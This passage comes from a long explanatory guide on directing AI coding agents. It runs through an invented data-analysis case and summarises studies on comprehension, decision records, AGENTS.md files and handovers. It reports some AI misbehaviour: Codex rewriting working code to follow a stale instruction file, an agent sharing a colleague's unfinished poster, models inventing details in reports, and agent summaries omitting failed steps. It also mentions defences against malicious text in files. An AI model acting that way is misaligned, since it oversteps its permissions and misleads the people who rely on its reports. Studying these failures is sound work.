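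Participants who kept more of the generated code and copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find errors. Five participants thought that their own mistakes while programming had shown them where to look later. Ten admitted they had checked the generated code only superficially. One had stopped once the tests passed and called the rest "a problem for my future self".

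*(Im)Paired Programming* comes closer to Ana's situation, because half of its 54 computer science students used an agent that edited the code directly. The other half had a chatbot restricted to short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Everyone had 50 minutes to build a game like tic-tac-toe on a larger board, in which each player places two symbols per turn. Agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Both groups then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions.

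| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

The averages are about 67% and 84%. On the second type, agent users did little better than chance. That gap is the largest in the table but probably the least important, since the two snippets do the same thing and someone could understand the program without recalling which one it contains. The gap on what the code is for probably matters more.

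There was no difference on the last type of question. The researchers suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding its code. The second explanation is plausible, because everyone could preview the game and click through it. Ana has no such preview, and her report looks the same whether it covers 12 clinics or 14.

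Finally, both groups had 20 minutes to extend their own game, this time with only the restricted chatbot. Agent users did about as well as the others. A statistical model suggests that their better starting code raised their results by about 18 percentage points and their poorer comprehension lowered them by about 20, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. The analysis doesn't establish that either effect was causal, but it could explain why a team might see no harm in its results while its understanding gets worse.

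Among the agent users, the seven who at some point accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who at some point let changes through by sending the next prompt. Those who accepted changes file by file also knew more about web development beforehand, and they still averaged less than the chatbot group.

### Results that show less harm, or none

Oertel and colleagues summarise three other experiments, which had mixed results. Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI assistance scored lower on a quiz afterwards, especially if they had let the AI write the code. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues had 15 people work on an existing code base with GitHub Copilot, which improved their performance on the task but not their comprehension. Those who frequently checked the work understood it much better. In a study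 of 21 people, Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI. However, participants who tended to follow the AI's lead did well only while they had it, and struggled with comprehension and with applying what they had done to new tasks.

A study of 15 or 21 people can easily miss a difference as large as the one Oertel and colleagues found. The results may also differ because the studies measured different kinds of understanding. An AI could harm one of these, such as learning a new library, understanding someone else's code base or knowing one's own program, without affecting the others.

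Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, compared what people produced with what they could explain. Ten experienced developers used GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar web application, in sessions of up to two and a quarter hours. For eight of them, how well they explained the solution matched their test results. One passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, and another passed few but explained it well. Groups whose prompts asked the agent to do more of the checking tended to do less testing themselves. With only ten people, this describes one sample, but the habit is worth watching for. If Ana asks the agent whether the dates are fine and it answers yes, she may feel that she has checked them.

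### How far these findings go

The tasks were small. Each programming task in Oertel and colleagues' study called for a single method (a short piece of a program), and the students' game took less than an hour. Ana's session, by contrast, lasted three hours and involved 60 choices. The gap probably grows with the size of the work, as some of the participants expected, but no experiment described here has tested that.

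Many of the participants were students, who may have less practice at reviewing code and less reason to care about the result. The models were also old. The students' agent ran on GPT-4.1, and Oertel and colleagues used a fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode turned off. Oertel and colleagues point out that better models could change the result in either direction. People would have to step in less often, so they would learn less along the way, but the code might also be closer to what they expected and easier to follow.

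Both main experiments partly measured memory. People said they had found most of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, and recognising one's own snippet also takes memory. Memory is useful to a director, who has to answer colleagues' questions, but it fades. No one tested the participants a week later, when the advantage of having written the code could be much smaller.

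So there is decent evidence that directors understand code less well when an AI writes it, at least shortly afterwards and for small programs. For a data analysis like Ana's, the evidence is indirect.

### When an AI can maintain the work

Some participants in *(Im)Paired Programming* doubted that this understanding matters. One asked what the point of learning was when the AI could build everything. This objection is stronger now than it was with the models in these studies. If an agent can fix and extend a program, a person who can't recall its function names has lost little. Most programmers never read the machine code their compilers produce, and this isn't considered a debt. The experiments also give the objection some support, since agent users extended their game about as well as the others even after losing the agent, which they would have kept in real work.

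The comparison with a compiler fails because a compiler translates instructions that already settle what the program should do, while an agent also makes choices that its instructions leave open. Someone has to know whether it made them correctly. A maintenance agent might detect that two clinics are missing. But it has no access to the phone call in which a clinic manager told Ana to count late cancellations, so if it finds that the report and the code disagree, it may well wrongly change the code to match the report. Tests don't establish that the agent chose correctly, because they check only what somebody thought to test.

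The objection therefore holds for much of the code, but not for the decisions in it. Ana doesn't need to know how the program matches patients between files, but she does need to know which patients it counts, because the clinics may act on the 18% and will ask her about it. How much more she needs to know depends on how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone would notice it. For a personal website, by contrast, it may be enough that the page looks right. Eleven of Oertel and colleagues' participants similarly said they were more comfortable leaving tasks to an AI when the tasks were less critical, less complex or easy to verify.

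### A self-test before handing over

The question types from these experiments can be turned into a short test for the director, which works best if Ana plans it before the session starts. Oertel and colleagues cite three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 people, in which offloading work improved immediate performance but worsened results on a surprise memory test. The harm almost disappeared when people knew a memory test was coming.

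1. Open a new agent session and give it the code, its output and the trajectory, but not the report. Ask it for four to six questions about choices that could change the result, starting with warnings and failed steps. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, a language model filled in prepared templates with details from each person's code, and between 94% and 100% of the questions passed the researchers' checks. Free-form questions may be less reliable.
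2. Answer in writing, from memory, without opening the report. "I don't know" is a useful answer.
3. Find the correct answers by running the code or reading its output. Don't take the agent's word for them.
4. Look up what the report says on each point.

Ana's test might look like this (the answers are invented, like the rest of the example):

| Type | Question | Ana's answer | Code and output | Report |
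| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is in it? | How many clinics do the results cover? | 14 | 12 | 14 |
| Which version is it? | Does a same-day rebooking count as missed or kept? | Missed | Kept | Doesn't say |
| What is it for? | Why does the analysis leave out last winter? | A strike closed several clinics | No reason given | Doesn't say |
| What if it changed? | What would the 18% become without late cancellations? | Still about 18% | 15% | Implies that they are already left out |

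If Ana's answer differs from the code, either she has misunderstood something or the agent has done something she didn't want, and she has to decide which. If the report differs from the code, one of them is wrong, regardless of what Ana knew. The first and last rows show the two errors she missed all afternoon. In the third row, Ana knows something that is recorded nowhere else, so she should tell Ben and Chen.

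The "what if" question should not be the only one asked, because people who used agents did as well as anyone on that type of question but worse on the others. Ana could also take two minutes to explain aloud how the analysis arrives at the 18%, and then compare her explanation with the code, as Qiao and colleagues did with their developers. If the result matters a lot, a colleague can change four figures or rules in a copy of the report and see whether she finds the changes. Someone should then delete the copy.

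Nobody has tested whether a self-test like this leads to fewer errors. One weakness is that the agent writing the questions has only the files to work from. It can test Ana on how the code treats late cancellations, but not on whether the clinic manager wanted them treated that way, so Ana should add a question or two about anything she decided outside the session.

The whole test should take 20 to 30 minutes, which is reasonable after three hours of work that other people will rely on. For a minor analysis, she could ask only the first question. If she can't answer something and has no time to find out, she should send it to Ben as an open question, because otherwise he will probably assume she knows the answer.

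## Choosing what to record from an AI session

During her self-test, Ana remembered that a strike closed several clinics last winter, which isn't written down anywhere. Unless she records it, anyone who wonders why that winter is missing has to ask her. Her tool saves a lot automatically, but that doesn't include the strike, and most of what it saves is of little use to Ben. So she has to decide which records to keep and who may read them.

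### One choice, recorded three ways

In the tool's log, the exchange about the rule on late cancellations begins with a calculation that counts only no-shows. Ana types "count late cancellations as missed too". The agent agrees, changes two lines of code, reruns the calculation and prints a new table. The exchange takes up about 90 lines, mostly the table. A reader can see what changed and when, but not why, because the reason came by phone.

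At five o'clock Ana asks the agent for a summary, which includes this sentence:

> Missed appointments include no-shows and late cancellations.

The sentence is accurate and takes three seconds to read, but it leaves out the rejected option. If the no-show definition then turns up in the report, Chen can't tell from the summary which of the two is out of date.

A *decision record* is a short note on one choice, with the alternatives and the reason. Ana could write hers in four lines:

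- Decision (Ana, 4 June): a late cancellation counts as missed, like a no-show.
- Rejected: counting no-shows only, as in the agent's first draft.
- Reason: a clinic manager told Ana by phone that both cost the clinic the same.
- Applies to: every year's records. Reconsider if clinics start refilling cancelled slots.

With this note, Chen would know that the second year's code must count late cancellations, and that the report uses the definition Ana rejected. After her self-test, Ana could add that counting only no-shows gives 15%. The note leaves out how late a cancellation must be to count, which is a separate choice and may need its own record.

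### Why to write the reason down at the time

Software developers have long tried to work out colleagues' reasons after the fact. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, traced the reasons for 63 changes to five open-source projects, all made by 2021. The messages attached to the changes mostly gave only the goal. The need for a change and the alternatives to it were more often in separate discussions. In one message, for example, a developer announced that the project was dropping support for a connection feature. The reason, a bug that crashed some Android phones, was in two discussion threads, one of which also listed workarounds developers had considered.

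The researchers then built a tool, Argus, that uses a language model to find such passages and summarise them. It found 93% of the relevant sentences, although only about half of the sentences it picked were relevant. Twelve programmers found its summaries useful. A tool can therefore recover a reason that somebody wrote down, but not one given only in a phone call like Ana's.

Writing the note at once helps because Ana still remembers her reason and the rejected option is still on the screen. A prompt note can also make the reason easier for others to trust. Counting late cancellations raises the estimated benefit from 15% to 18%, so a sceptic might suspect that Ana chose the rule to get the higher figure. Unlike an explanation written a month later, a note dated before she saw either figure would answer that suspicion.

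Ana can't do this for all 60 choices. People usually write decision records only for major choices, but *AssumptionMiner* (2026) describes a system that automatically records small assumptions while an AI writes code. Ana could do something similar by having the agent list each assumption as it makes it, then writing up the few that could change the 18% figure. The list will miss assumptions that the agent doesn't recognise as assumptions, and the agent's stated reasons may be guesses.

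### What each record keeps and loses

| Record | Keeps | Loses | Useful to | How it goes out of date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full transcript | Everything Ana and the agent wrote to each other | Calls, and reasons nobody typed | Ana, or someone with a specific question | Later choices replace earlier ones without any mark |
| Trajectory | The agent's stated reasoning, actions and tool outputs | Most of Ana's reasons | Someone tracing an error | The code changes after the session |
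| Summary | Main results and choices | Rejected options, warnings, doubts | Ben, for a first look | Work continues after it |
| Specification | What the work is meant to do | What it really does | Ben, Chen and their agents | Goals change and nobody edits it |
| Decision record | One choice, its alternatives and the reason | Choices nobody noticed | Anyone | A later decision replaces it |
| Instruction file | Standing rules and facts | Usually the reasons | Mainly agents | The code or the team's practice changes |

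Only the trajectory contains the warning about the two clinics, which is a good reason to keep the trajectory even if hardly anyone reads it.

Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2026), in *How Much Can AI Understand?*, draw on two studies of experienced Wikipedia editors to argue that an AI summary of a group discussion can erase minority opinions and suggest more agreement than there was. The group may then act on a decision that some members never accepted. This is a position paper and doesn't measure how often this happens. They advise linking each summary to the original discussion, which would take Ana very little effort. The section on reviewing covers further problems with summaries written specifically for reviewers.

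A specification is the only record in the table that can show the agent did the wrong thing, because the others mostly describe what happened. It helps only if people maintain it, and the Microsoft researchers' own repository showed how easily recorded goals become outdated. Some researchers call the resulting shortage of recorded goals and reasons *intent debt*.

### Do instruction files help agents?

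Many coding agents load a plain-text instruction file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session. Researchers also call it a context file. The file seems the obvious place to record anything that colleagues' agents should know.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether such files help. They ran four pairings of agent and model on 300 tasks from popular software projects, and on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written context files. An attempt succeeded if the finished code passed the tests. AI-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4%, also at a higher cost. All three changes in success rate could easily be chance, although the developers' files did significantly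 better than the AI-written ones.

The agents did act on what the files said. When a file mentioned a tool called uv, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, but they almost never used it otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the cost. Most of the files included a general overview of the project, but these overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out AI-written files for now, and limiting human-written ones to requirements that aren't in the project's ordinary documentation.

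Two other studies are more favourable. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the agent Codex redo 124 small changes with and without the project's AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median time fell from 99 seconds to 70, and the median amount of text the agent produced fell by 17%. The total amount of text the agent processed, including what it read, didn't change significantly. The researchers didn't measure whether the code was correct.

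Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, did find more successes with guidance. They had a model invent ten bug-fixing tasks for a project, attempt them with the current guidance, judge the attempts and revise the guidance, over three to five rounds. An agent then solved 33.0% of a separate set of real tasks with the refined guidance, 28.3% with the unrefined version and 25.5% with none. Almost all the gain came from producing a testable fix more often, since about 59% of the testable fixes were correct in all three conditions.

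These results conflict less than they seem to. An agent can finish sooner without succeeding more often, so Lulla and colleagues' savings are compatible with Gloaguen and colleagues' flat success rates. The difference in cost is harder to reconcile, but Lulla and colleagues used only small changes and selected files for their content.

Whether a context file helps probably depends most on what the agent lacks. Shepard and Albrecht used a small model and deliberately limited how much text it could take in, so it often got lost, and directions helped. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested two stronger agents on up to 17 tasks each and found no measurable effect on success, though with so few tasks the study would often have missed even a large effect. The near misses that Khatri examined came from faulty engineering, which no fact in a file would have fixed. When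 one project's file warned that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes, Claude Code ran the full set less often and tended to finish sooner.

That kind of warning is worth including because the agent would otherwise take longer to learn it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise describes a plausible role for narrow rules that prevent a known failure. For the clinic team, one such rule would be "if a file won't convert, stop and name the clinic".

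All the success rates above depend on tests, and an agent could pass every test in Ana's project with either definition of a missed appointment. So those rates aren't evidence against putting the rule on late cancellations in an instruction file. If anything, the finding that agents follow specific instructions is a reason to put it there.

### When the instruction file is wrong

Agents also follow instructions that are out of date. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. They had Claude Code and Codex add a feature to each. The agents followed the file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80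 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu think this happens because the model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, which models learn to rank lower. That ranking protects against malicious text hidden in files. When a sentence added to the user's own instructions gave existing code precedence and asked the agent to report every inconsistency, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4% to 91%.

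Ana's team can safely use only half of that sentence. If the code took precedence, the agent would use the right definition of a missed appointment, but it would also put the number of clinics at 12, which is an error in the code. The team should have the agent report each conflict and wait for a person to decide.

How often files are wrong depends on what they contain. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 3,346 open-source projects and estimate that only 2.2% of references to files and folders were real errors. But of 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, the code broke 18% on the day someone wrote them, and nearly all of those rules stayed broken. Such rules often describe the design a team wants, so a team should mark whether each line is a fact or an aim, since an agent has no other way to tell.

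Evidence is mixed on whether teams keep their AI instruction files up to date. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 74% of AI configuration files never changed after their first version. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 popular public repositories, found that four in five sets of instructions were later edited, according to Ghimire and Damian. It also found that 74% of the instructions gave no reason. Someone who doesn't know why a rule exists can't easily judge whether it still applies, so a rule in an instruction file should point to its decision record.

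A correct rule may also fail to reach a colleague's agent. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, shows that the agents look for different file names. One reads only the first matching file it finds, and another blocks a whole file if part of it resembles an attack. If Chen and Ana use different agents, Chen should check that his or her own agent has loaded the rule.

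### Who may see what

Ana's trajectory probably contains patients' details, because the agent printed rows of the records while looking for odd dates. Ben may be allowed to see them, but others with access to the team's folder may not be. The transcript may also include blunt remarks about a colleague. A four-line decision record can usually go to everyone, though Ana should ask the clinic manager before adding a name.

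Access becomes harder to control when an AI reads the records and passes them on. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that joined the chats and documents of more than 20 teams at a large technology company for five months. They interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams. One interviewee had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder and mentioned in the chat that it was going well. The agent then posted a link to the poster. It had permission to open the file but no way of detecting that the owner didn't want anyone to see it yet.

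The developers had prevented the agent from using people's private conversations with it in group chats. This protected confidences but made the agent less useful. One participant compared the agent with a human program manager, who can act sensibly on something heard in private without repeating it. Another worried that the agent would carry what it learned in a space for 20 people into one for 1,500. Some people moved discussions about hiring to places the agent couldn't read.

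The agent also treated every file in a shared folder as current. It cited old notes "like it's the law of the land", as one participant put it, and flagged differences between successive versions as errors. One morning, developers found a pile of these comments and lost time checking them.

Interviews with 17 people at one company can't show how common these problems are. The agent's developers were also among the paper's authors, although they had no access to the raw interviews. Still, the interviews suggest a drawback to recording everything. Several participants felt watched, and one thought the team might be using its chat less. If people discuss their doubts and disagreements elsewhere, the record won't include the reasons that colleagues most need.

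An AI may also see more of the team's work than any person does. In the simulations in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026), the AI agent saw everything the team had done, while each simulated colleague saw only their own actions and the shared chat. The experiments didn't vary this difference, so they don't show whether it helps or harms.

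One study tested a shared record. Before starting a data analysis, the team wrote down who knew what, who was responsible for what, and what evidence the answer needed. It also chose which actions required a particular member's approval. On a scale from 0 to 1, an AI working alone scored 0.71. With two simulated colleagues it scored 0.63, and with both the record and the approvals it scored 0.76. Three-person teams with only the record scored 0.69, and those with only approvals, assigned in advance, scored 0.64. The margins of error are wide and a language model played all the people, but it is plausible that recording who knows statistics helps more if some actions also require that person's approval.

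### Tools that make the context visible

A director usually can't tell which parts of a long session still influence the agent. Ana, for example, may have told it to forget a discarded idea but have no way to check that it did. In *Mixed-Initiative Context*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this with Contextify, a chat system that displays the messages on a map. Users can switch a message off, edit it, or move a side question to its own branch to keep it from affecting the main line. The AI can suggest changes to the structure, which take effect only if the user approves.

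Messages that a user switches off stay on Contextify's map, so the map could also serve as a record of rejected options. In an exploratory study, Li and colleagues compared Contextify with an ordinary chat, looking at how people managed the context, how they responded to the AI's suggestions, and how much control they felt. These questions are about the person in the session, and a colleague who reads the map later might still find it as hard to follow as a transcript.

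Aporia, the tool that asks programmers yes-or-no design questions, produces something closer to a set of decision records. It saves each answer in a list called the Decision Bank, where the programmer can edit or withdraw it. In an example from Kasibatla and colleagues, someone decides that authors and reviewers of conference papers shouldn't learn each other's names. Aporia then writes tests for that decision and runs them on the finished code. If a later change breaks the decision, rerunning the tests should reveal it, which an ordinary note can't do. Programmers in the study used the list to check the agent's code, which may be why they understood their features better than with Claude Code. However, nobody tested whether a colleague could learn as much from the list alone.

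### Linking the record to the work

People also need to be able to find a record from the work it explains. Software teams save changes as *commits*, each with a short message. When an agent helped, the message sometimes has a line naming it as co-author, and Ghimire and Damian used such traces to identify agents' work. The line shows that an agent took part, but not which session produced the change or what anyone decided in it. The session's log may be stored elsewhere. *Harness Engineering* describes an agent, OpenClaw, that saves each session's transcript in a folder on the user's computer, where colleagues won't come across it.

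Ana's team can make the connection by hand:

1. Before the session, Ana tells the agent to keep a list of its assumptions and failed steps in a separate file.
2. During the session, she writes a four-line record whenever she overrules the agent, drops an option, or uses information from outside the session. That would cover the late cancellations and the strike.
3. Afterwards, she corrects any document that a decision has overtaken, starting with the report's definition. If she can't correct it, she marks it as superseded.
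4. She saves the transcript and trajectory in a folder with restricted access, and agrees with Ben when to delete them.
5. She puts the session's date and identifier, and links to the decision records, in the commit message and at the end of the report.

Six decision records, at two or three minutes each, would take Ana about 15 minutes. She is most likely to skip the third step, because by then the analysis looks finished and the outdated definition isn't causing her any trouble.

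## Handing over unfinished work

By Thursday evening Ana has a report, working code, a few decision records and a restricted folder with the full trajectory. Chen takes over on Monday. A *handover* transfers responsibility for unfinished work, so as well as having the files, Chen needs to know what is still open, what is likely to go wrong and which jobs are now Chen's.

Hospitals have studied this problem most closely, because doctors and nurses hand over patients at every shift change and mistakes during a handover can injure people.

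### SBAR and I-PASS

SBAR stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. Nurses also use it for urgent phone calls to doctors. Ana's version might be: "The 18% covers only 12 of 14 clinics. The other two write dates in an unusual format, and the conversion failed. The figure may change once those clinics are included. I recommend fixing the dates before adding the second year."

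I-PASS has five parts. The middle column below follows AHRQ's *Tool: I-PASS*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

| Part | On a hospital ward | In Ana's handover to Chen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illness severity | Stable, "watcher" or unstable | The result is usable, with a known fault |
| Patient summary | Events leading up to admission, treatment so far, current assessment | The question, what the agent did, what Ana decided |
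| Action list | Tasks, each with a deadline and an owner | Who fixes the two clinics' dates, and by when |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What is going on, and what to do if it changes | What to do if the older files won't convert either |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver sums up, asks questions and restates the key tasks | Chen writes back how late cancellations will count |

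The last part is the easiest to leave out because the sender feels finished by then, but it is the only part that lets the sender check whether the receiver understood the message as intended.

### Does I-PASS reduce errors?

Starmer, Spector and colleagues introduced I-PASS on children's wards at nine North American hospitals (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). They counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the program, and then counted again for six months at the same time of year as the first count. Research nurses looked for errors in medical records, incident reports and daily surveys of the doctors. Two physicians then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

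Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable injuries from medical care fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Unpreventable injuries stayed about the same, which suggests that the improvement wasn't just due to healthier patients or poorer recording of harm. Spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

The study had no comparison hospitals, though, and the nurses collecting the data knew which period they were in. The error rate fell clearly at six of the nine hospitals and rose somewhat at two others. Without the hospital that had the largest fall, the overall reduction would be about 17% instead of 23%. Medication errors, which made up about half of all errors at the start, hardly changed.

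Besides the list of headings, the hospitals got a two-hour workshop for doctors, an hour of role play, feedback from senior colleagues who watched the doctors hand over, and a campaign with a logo and posters. The study can't show which parts mattered, so a team that only copies the five headings into a template can't count on the 23%.

Later evidence is mixed. ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) reports that major harm linked to handovers fell by 47% in a larger study of I-PASS across several specialties. That figure comes from doctors' own reports in surveys with a 58.6% response rate. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of ten years of research, rates the evidence for I-PASS as moderate and for SBAR as low. The favourable I-PASS results come mostly from the team that developed it. Two randomised trials found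 no significant effect on patients, but they measured outcomes such as length of stay, which a better handover may barely affect.

SBAR is also harder to follow than it looks. In one of the reviews that AHRQ draws on, staff followed the structure much more closely only in classroom studies, and improvements on real wards were small to moderate. Following a structure can also do harm. *Patient handoff protocols*, a trade-press summary of another review, warns that staff sometimes pass on only what the protocol lists and leave out other valuable information.

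### Why hospital results may not carry over

The next doctor can examine the patient. Chen can similarly rerun the code, but won't learn about the strike that way. A patient's chart also has predictable contents, such as allergies and medications, which a checklist can include. Nobody would have thought to add "clinics the agent dropped without stopping" to a checklist before it first happened.

The bigger difference is that someone handing over AI work may not know about many of the choices made in it. I-PASS helps people pass on what they know, and an outgoing doctor has usually seen the patient and made or approved the main decisions. In the invented count from earlier, Ana was unaware of 28 of the 60 choices in her own session. Even if she told Chen everything she knew, he would not learn about those 28 unless Ana or someone else first looked through the code and trajectory.

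AHRQ distinguishes shift changes within a unit from transfers between units, where a new team takes over and provides a different kind of care. Its review covers only shift changes, mostly between doctors in teaching hospitals. Chen's situation on Monday is roughly like a shift change. If the clinics later asked a software company to build the analysis into their booking system, that would be more like a transfer, and the company would need much more explanation than Chen does.

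### When one side is an AI

Chen will do most of Monday's work through a new agent session, which requires a second handover, from a person to an AI. The agent can read the whole folder in a minute. But as Wen and colleagues found with incomplete research questions, agents often don't notice that something is missing and seldom ask. The note therefore has to state which file is out of date and which rule applies. The receiver's synthesis takes very little time here. Before the agent touches any files, Chen can ask it to list the definitions it will use and the clinics it expects to find. A correct list shows that the agent has received the rule, and a test with a few invented records would show whether its code follows the rule.

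An AI agent may also hand unfinished work to a person, for example when it reaches a spending limit or gets stuck. Its closing message may leave out a failed step, so it is safer to ask the agent for the last step it completed, the files it changed, every step that failed and anything still running. Someone can then check each item against the record of the agent's actions.

Handover is urgent when automation, in a car or an aircraft for example, reaches its limits and returns control at once. The driver has no time to read a note and may be holding the wheel before understanding the traffic. Endsley and Kiris found that people with low situation awareness decide more slowly, so much of the preparation has to happen while the automation is still working. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) cites research on interruptions in which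 people's memory of less important goals faded, and they recovered it by returning to cues in their surroundings. A display should therefore show the person the most relevant cues at the moment of takeover.

Office work has milder emergencies. If Ana's agent stopped at ten to five, halfway through rewriting the appointments table, she would first need to know whether the table was safe to use as it was, and could find out later how the agent had got there.

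### Combining a log with a person's account

Someone with time to write a handover can draw on the system's log and on a person's memory. Both are incomplete, and they can disagree. Bishop and colleagues built a system that combines the two and tested it on a game.

Thirteen students each moved a character around a map loosely based on a hospital floor, with five patients in separate rooms. They had to fetch medicines from storerooms, find particular members of staff and carry messages back. They had ten minutes, with a two-minute memory game halfway through as a distraction, and nobody could finish. Each player then had five minutes to write a report for a successor who knew nothing about the game. The log recorded movements, pickups and deliveries, but by design it excluded all dialogue, including patients' requests and hints.

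The system combined the two sources as follows:

1. Fixed rules turn each log entry into a simple fact, such as who is in which room.
2. A language model rewrites the player's sentences in set forms such as "Oliver is in room 2", and rules turn these into the same kind of fact.
3. The system matches facts about the same person or thing, working out where it can who "someone in room 1" is.
4. It marks each fact as supported by both sources, supported by one, or disputed. For a disputed fact it keeps both versions.
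5. It removes facts that later events have overtaken. Once Lily has received her medicine, "Lily needs medicine" goes.
6. A language model writes the report from what remains, arranged by room.

In Ana's case, the fourth step would have put "14 clinics" from her account beside "12 clinics" from the log. However, the reports in the study didn't show readers the marks, so a successor couldn't tell whether both sources supported a fact or it came only from a tired player's memory.

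### Why a false location costs more than silence

The researchers scored each report by how much searching it would spare a successor. Suppose Lily is in room 1, there are five patient rooms, and finding her without help takes 50 units of searching. (The 50 is invented, but the scoring rules are from the paper.) A report that places her in the west wing, which contains two of the five rooms, scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 of the 50, or 30 units. A report that names the right room scores all 50.

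A false statement earns no credit and incurs a penalty equal to the full search effort. The researchers triple that penalty in the combined score because the successor goes to the wrong place and then still has to search.

| What the report gives | Search cost left | Penalty | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Lily is in room 1" (true) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Lily is in the west wing" (true) | 20 | 0 | 20 |
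| Nothing about Lily | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| "Lily is in room 4" (false) | 50 | 3 × 50 = 150 | 200 |

The false room costs four times as much as silence. Bishop and colleagues chose the multiplier of three by judgment, but even with a multiplier of one, the false room would cost 100, twice as much as silence.

By the same numbers, a sender should be more than 75% sure before stating a location as fact. If the sender is right with probability *p*, the average loss from naming a room is 200 × (1 − *p*), compared with 50 for leaving it out. Someone who is 60% sure does better to leave the room out, or to write "maybe room 4, check first", an option the formula doesn't cover. Writing "14 clinics" in Ana's report was the same kind of mistake as naming the wrong room. If the report had given no number, Chen might have counted the clinics.

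### What the five kinds of report achieved

Bishop and colleagues produced five reports for each of the 13 unfinished games and scored all 65. The table gives medians, and lower costs are better.

| Report | Combined cost | Range | Share of cost from false information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The player's own report | 1,151 | 23–2,024 | 35% |
| Both sources combined, short version | 370 | 150–966 | 37% |
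| Both sources combined, full version | 361 | 192–789 | 55% |
| Log only, through the same system | 275 | 150–552 | 0% |
| Both sources given directly to a language model | 773 | 370–1,346 | 68% |

The short combined reports saved a successor an estimated 549 units of searching, compared with 159 for the players' own reports. They also saved significantly more than reports from the log alone. False information added 46 units of searching in the short combined reports and 136 in the players' own. When the language model received both sources directly, its reports saved about as much searching as the short combined reports, but false information added 180 units. The model repeated players' mistakes and included details that were in neither source.

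Using both the log and the players' reports saved more searching than using either alone, which supports Bishop and colleagues' conclusion that two sources are better than one. But the log alone did best on the combined cost, because the players' reports introduced errors that the log couldn't correct. The researchers treat the combined cost as descriptive and didn't test the difference. So whether to include a person's account depends on how much harm a false statement does and whether the report marks unconfirmed statements.

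One player wrote the best of the 65 reports, which had a cost of about 23. Some people write excellent handovers without help, but the median player did much worse than any of the automated versions.

The short version covered only what was still outstanding. It saved a successor about as much searching as the full version, so it saved more per token (a short piece of text), at 2.64 units compared with 1.56. This gives some support for writing a one-page note with links rather than a complete account.

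All these results come from GPT-4.1-mini, a small, old model. The researchers repeated two of the conditions with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The median combined cost was 233 with their system and 203 when the model simply received both sources. A team with a current model probably doesn't need the six steps to get a good draft. It may still want the list of disputed facts, which a single finished text doesn't provide, but it could ask the model for that list separately.

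Nobody in the study took over an unfinished game, so the scores only estimate how much searching a report would spare an imaginary player. The log was also always correct, which real records aren't. The researchers deliberately left the dialogue out of the log, so real logs may leave less for people to add.

### What people wrote that the log didn't contain

On average, 56% of the clauses in players' reports described the current state of the game. Another 35% contained what the researchers call *knowledge transfer*, meaning things a newcomer wouldn't know even with a complete view of the current state. Players recommended an order of work, described where people tended to be, explained which steps had to come first, and warned about dead ends. The share of knowledge transfer varied from none to 66%.

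The scoring gave no credit for any of this, and the system mostly dropped it. Bishop and colleagues regard that as a real drawback of their design. They suggest that the system reconstruct and check the current state while the person supplies intent, strategy and warnings. They also suggest that the final report keep the person's contributions in their own words and mark them as unconfirmed. The players were new to the game and may have found their discoveries especially worth sharing. But Chen is new to Ana's analysis too, and Ana could now tell Chen things that no table of results contains, such as that the agent carries on after a failed conversion.

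### Handover notes drafted by a language model

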